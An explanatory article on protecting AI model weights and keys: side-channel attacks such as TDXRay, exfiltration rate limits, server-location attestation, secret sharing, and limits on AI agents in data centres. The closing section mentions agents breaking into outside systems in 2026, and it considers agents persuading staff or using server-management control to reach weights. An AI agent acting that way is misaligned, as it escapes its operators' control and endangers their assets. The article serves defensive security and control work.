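### How much of a model leaks through side channels?

Researchers have measured several leaks from AI systems, but most reveal something other than the weights. The KAIST team used an antenna to recover a model's layer structure. In 2026, an attack called TDXRay recovered users' prompts word for word from a language model running in an Intel TDX virtual machine. Before a model processes a prompt, a program looks up each fragment of it in a table. The researchers observed which parts of the table the program accessed and worked out the words without breaking any encryption.

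HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, used patterns in encrypted memory to extract weights. This is closer to what model owners fear, but researchers test such attacks on networks far smaller than the leading models. Manufacturers increasingly assemble processors from several smaller chips, sometimes from different companies. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that a malicious chip among these could observe the weights as they move between the others, helped by the regular pattern of that traffic. They call this an unaddressed gap, but don't report anyone stealing weights this way.

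The size of a large model is a considerable obstacle. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. At the speeds researchers have measured for other attacks, a key and a terabyte of weights would take very different times to steal:

| Attack | Measured speed | A 256-bit key | A terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSpectre | 15 bits an hour | 17 hours | 61 million years |
| RAMBleed | 0.3 bits a second | 14 minutes | 845,000 years |
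| Meltdown | 503 kilobytes a second | Under a millisecond | 23 days |

A slow side channel, such as RAMBO's radio signals, threatens the key far more than the weights. Meltdown was fast enough to threaten the weights too, but operating systems now block it.

RAND's proposed limit on how fast data can leave relies on the same difference in size. A server limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years to send out a terabyte. But a thief who controls 1,000 such servers could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 28 hours. The limit's effectiveness therefore seems to depend heavily on whether it covers each server or the whole data centre. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. No practical limit protects a key, which could be sent out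 in about three milliseconds even at 10 kilobytes a second.

### Proof of Cloud

Because TEEs don't stop interposers, a customer needs to know who has physical access to the server. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the chip's location, which could be a guarded data centre or a dishonest operator's garage.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add evidence from the server's TPM, the same kind of security component that limits PIN guesses on a laptop. The cloud company issues a certificate for each TPM in its buildings. In the stronger version of the scheme, where the customer's service rents a whole server, the steps are:

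1. As the server starts, an Intel feature records fingerprints of its firmware and hypervisor in the TPM.
2. The server's software creates a signing key that works only while those fingerprints match an approved set.
3. The protected virtual machine includes a fingerprint of the signing key in its Intel attestation report.
4. The TPM signs a statement about the same signing key, which links the key to the cloud company's certificate.
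5. The customer checks both chains of signatures and confirms that the measurements agree. Both answers must also contain a random number the customer has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse old ones.

The scheme is designed to stop an operator who runs the virtual machine at home and forwards requests meant for its TPM to an honest server in a data centre. The signing key works only on the server that created it, and a substitute key wouldn't match the fingerprint in the Intel report. The measurements can't identify a server on their own, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. The scheme therefore also seems to depend on the approved software rejecting requests forwarded from a virtual machine running elsewhere.

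Rezabek and colleagues prove that their scheme behaves like an ideal TEE that can truthfully report its location, even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, that the server wasn't tampered with before it arrived, and that the cloud company won't physically attack its own machines. They defend the last assumption by arguing that the company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack.

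That is a reasonable argument about a company, but a bribed technician doesn't bear the company's losses, and a government may be able to force the company to cooperate. The customer can now check *which* company to trust. In the simpler version, where the cloud company also runs the hypervisor and a software TPM, even the link between the virtual machine and the building depends on the company's honesty.

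### TEE Anchor

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does not use the TPM. Each processor with a TEE has a unique number, which appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificates. An organisation signs a certificate for the number of each machine it manages. The customer checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor's number matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

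This extra check works even against an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from a machine at home, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's number, and the organisation has issued no certificate for that number. The check takes about five milliseconds, whereas getting a signed statement from a physical TPM takes about 550.

The two approaches have different weaknesses. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a certificate of ownership, such as one Intel offers, doesn't stop a dishonest insider from running an altered hypervisor on approved hardware. TEE Anchor doesn't stop this either. A TEE is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, but Skyfall and StackWarp show that it sometimes doesn't. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own flaws, including one that attackers could exploit without physical access. A customer with enough at stake could require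 both kinds of evidence.

Sakurai also compares several alternatives:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud company, through the TPM | Needs suitable TPM support, and so far works only with Intel's TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Doesn't check the hypervisor |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
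| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD chips only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Registration can require costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the machine |

None of these schemes detects an interposer. A TEE Anchor certificate shows that an organisation registered a chip and hasn't withdrawn its approval. If a technician tampers with the server a year later, or the organisation sells it and forgets to cancel the certificate, the customer's check still succeeds. The organisation's signing key is also another target for theft, because a thief could use it to approve their own machines.

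### Limiting the harm of a stolen key

No data centre can rule out theft, so operators should also make stolen keys less useful. The simplest way is to make them expire. An access token stolen at a random point in its life will work for another six months on average if it lasts a year, and for another 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. Short lifetimes achieve little if the thief can use the stolen token to get a new one.

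A program making ten requests a second could make 18,000 before a half-hour access token expires, so the token's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. An agent that prepares sales reports, for example, needs to read the sales records but not to change them, read the payroll or create accounts. RAND applies the same idea to people who work with model weights. At SL3, they can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

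An agent often doesn't need to hold a key. A separate machine can keep the key and sign requests on the agent's behalf, after checking each one against fixed rules. Spectre and RAMBleed can't steal the key from the agent's server because the key is never stored there. The agent can still request a harmful signature, so the protection depends on how well the rules catch such requests. For example, a payment service can easily enforce a daily limit of $1,000, but checking whether a $900 invoice is genuine is harder.

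The machine that keeps the key can also protect it against physical attack. IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, erased its keys if somebody opened its case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. RAND recommends developing similar modules for AI models. Protecting a model this way is much harder than protecting a key, because the module would have to contain enough computing power to run the model.

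### Splitting a key among several holders

An owner can also divide a key so that no single machine holds it. In a 3-of-5 split, five machines each hold a share, any three shares are enough to recover the key, and two reveal nothing about it.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 37 and all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The owner picks two random numbers, say 12 and 5, and forms

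*f*(*x*) = 37 + 12*x* + 5*x*² mod 101.

The shares are the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 54, 81, 17, 64 and 20. Three points determine a curve of this kind, and the key is its value at 0. From the first three shares, the holders can calculate

*f*(0) = 3 × 54 − 3 × 81 + 17 = −64,

which is the same as 37, since −64 + 101 = 37. Someone with only two shares can draw exactly one such curve through every possible key from 0 to 100, so all the keys remain equally likely.

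Suppose each machine has a 5 per cent chance of being breached in a year, independently of the others. The thief needs at least three, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12 per cent. This is 43 times safer than keeping the key on one machine. Keeping a full copy on all five would raise the risk to 23 per cent, because any one breach would be enough. The split also protects against accidents, since the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key.

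The calculation depends heavily on independence. If all five machines use the same processor, one flaw could expose every share. In the next table, each machine still has a 5 per cent chance of being breached overall, but part of that risk comes from a flaw they share:

| Chance of a breach through the shared flaw | Chance that the thief gets the key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 1.06% |
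| 5% | 5% |

A 1 per cent chance of a shared failure makes the key about nine times easier to steal. If the whole risk is shared, the split gives no protection against theft. TEEs make shared failure more likely because, as Asad and colleagues put it, they replace trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", the chip maker. An owner should therefore put the shares on different makers' hardware, in different buildings and under different administrators. If one person can log in to all five machines with the same password, anyone who steals that password can reach every share. RAND's requirement for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5 also depends on the layers not failing together.

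The thief may also collect shares slowly. Over three years, the risk in the independent case rises to about 2.3 per cent. If the owner replaces all the shares every year, using new random numbers but keeping the same key, the thief can't combine old shares with new ones, and the three-year risk falls to about 0.35 per cent.

If three holders reassemble the key on one machine, an attacker again has a single target. For signatures, they can avoid this with threshold signing, in which each holder computes part of the signature and nobody sees the whole key. Model weights are harder to protect. Splitting the key protects a stored copy, but a running model needs its weights in usable form on its processors, so an attacker who can read those processors' memory doesn't need the key.

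### Giving AI agents access

An operator that lets AI agents work in its data centre can enforce some promises with technology, while others depend on people:

| Promise | What engineers can build | What still depends on people and buildings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read the signing key | A separate machine that signs on its behalf | Honest administrators for that machine |
| The agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day | A limit that the payment service enforces | Whoever can change the limit |
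| The agent can't send out the model weights | No direct access to the weights, and a hardware limit on outgoing data | Nobody carrying out a drive or connecting a cable |
| The cloud company can't read a customer's data | An updated TEE, which stops the hypervisor from reading memory directly but doesn't rule out side channels such as the one TDXRay used | Nobody tampering with the memory, and nobody who controls the server's software exploiting a side channel |
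| The server is in a guarded building | A certificate that links the chip to an organisation | The organisation's guards, records and honesty |

The first two promises are the strongest because they don't depend on predicting what the agent will try, and they hold even if it is far more capable than its owners expected. The agent never has the key or the power to raise the limit, so it would have to break into another machine or persuade a person to help. Agents broke into outside systems in 2026, so operators should plan for break-ins as well as persuasion.

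An agent that manages the servers is more dangerous, because it controls the hypervisor. The known interposer attacks on TEEs require both that control and physical access to the machine. An operator can make these attacks much harder by never giving both to the same person or agent. For instance, if the agent asks for a technician to open a server, a person should have to approve the visit without relying on the agent's account of the problem. A second technician could check the memory slots for an interposer before the server returns to service.
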